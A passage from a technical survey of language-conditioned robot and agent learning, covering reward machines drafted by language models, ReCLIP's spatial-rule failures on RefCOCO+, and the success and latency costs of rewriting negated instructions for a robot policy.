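It is unclear how much of this comes from the split, because Cui and colleagues also added a segmentation model that outlines each object and retrained a small part of CLIP, and they didn't test the system with the sentence left whole. The system did worse than *CLIPORT* on some tasks that need several steps in order. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 11.4 on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, compared with 47.3 for *CLIPORT*.

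### Reward machines

Order and prohibition also matter to agents that learn from rewards. Both can be made explicit with a reward machine, a small automaton with a list of states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. In *ARM-FM*, the method that Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared with a CLIP reward, a language model uses a description of the task to write the machine and a short Python function to detect each event. A second model checks the draft, and a person can correct it.

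For a task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, GPT-4o wrote this machine:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Agent has the key | Key in hand | 0.2 |
| Key in hand | Door is open | Door open | 0.3 |
| Key in hand | Agent no longer has the key | Start | −0.2 |
| Door open | Agent reaches the goal | Finished | 1.0 |

If $u_t$ is the machine's state at time t and $e_t$ the event, then the next state and the agent's reward are

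$$u_{t+1}=\delta(u_t,e_t),\qquad r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+R(u_t,e_t)$$

where δ and R are the rules and rewards in the table, and $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is the task's own reward. An open door earns nothing until the agent has had the key, so the agent can't collect the rewards out of order. The agent also receives a vector describing the current step, such as picking up a key, and never has to interpret the whole instruction at once.

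The machines shown in the paper penalise lost progress but contain no outright prohibition, though one would be easy to add. For "put the red block in the bowl without touching the blue block", touching the blue block could trigger a penalty and move the machine from any state to a failed state it cannot leave. The failure would still be recorded after the gripper let go of the block, whereas a similarity reward depends only on the current view.

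On three hard tasks in the grid world MiniGrid, only the agent with a reward machine learned anything, and it earned nearly the maximum reward. An agent with an exploration bonus failed, as did a language model acting directly. In a game like Minecraft, the agent with a reward machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same agent without the reward machine made almost no progress. An agent that had trained on two other tasks also solved a new task made up of familiar steps.

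Better handling of language explains only part of these results. In MiniGrid, the Python functions read the simulator's internal record of what the agent is carrying and whether a door is open. A CLIP reward has to get this information from the image, and so would a real robot.

The language model also made mistakes. People had to correct the machines for two MiniGrid tasks and for the simulated robot arm, where the original rewards led the arm to grasp an object and then not move it. The printed machine for the diamond task, which nobody corrected, attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the wrong state, so as written it would reward only the wood. The agent still learned the whole sequence, so it probably trained with different code. A person can at least find such an error by reading the machine, which isn't possible with a sentence vector.

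### What splitting costs

ReCLIP's errors show where splitting goes wrong. On RefCOCO+, the spatial rules spoiled 75 answers that were correct without them. The overall scores imply that they fixed about 120 others. Subramanian and colleagues traced the 75 failures to these causes, with two counted twice:

- In 52 cases, the rule didn't fit the picture. "Chair under dog" means directly under, for example, but the rule accepts any chair whose centre is lower than the dog's.
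- In 14 cases, the system dropped words, as when "girl sitting in back" became just "girl".
- In 7 cases, the parser missed the main noun.
- In 4 cases, the phrase fitted more than one object.

Most of the trouble therefore came from the rules rather than the parser. A better language model would improve the parsing but wouldn't fix a poor definition of "under". Even simple definitions depend on the viewpoint. ReCLIP treats "behind" as higher up in the picture, while Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples that translate "below" as "behind".

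A fixed list of relations is also incomplete. ReCLIP has no rule for "with" or for "the second dog from the right". When GPT-3 produces a relation that isn't on the list, Xu and colleagues' system substitutes the listed relation with the most similar CLIP text vector. The result then depends on how the encoder represents relation words, which splitting the instruction was supposed to avoid.

Some phrases can't be split correctly without looking at the scene. "Put the block in the bowl in the box" can refer to a block that is already in the bowl or to a bowl that is already in the box. "The lightest brown block" is also difficult because an encoder that scores one crop at a time doesn't compare the blocks with each other. Cui and colleagues' robot failed on that phrase, though they attribute the error to CLIP's trouble with similar colours.

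A language model can take the scene into account, but its rewrites can lower success on affirmative instructions. In NegaBench's rewriting baseline, a chat model rewords each instruction for π0.5. Success reached 55.70% on negated instructions but fell from 92.77% to 71.58% on affirmative ones. Rewriting is also harder than splitting, because it has to produce a single affirmative sentence that covers everything allowed. For "any food except the chips", code could list the foods and remove the chips. But π0.5 accepts only a sentence, so the code would then have to choose one of the remaining foods and name it. Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

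Rewriting also slows the robot down, because the chat model runs every time the policy needs a new batch of movements. Li and colleagues don't say by how much. On their real arm, π0.5 averaged 482 milliseconds per response, and NegaAlign's extra layers inside the policy added only 13 milliseconds. A parser that needs only the words can run once per instruction, and the code that follows takes almost no time. In *CompCPZ*, it combined the regions in less than a millisecond.
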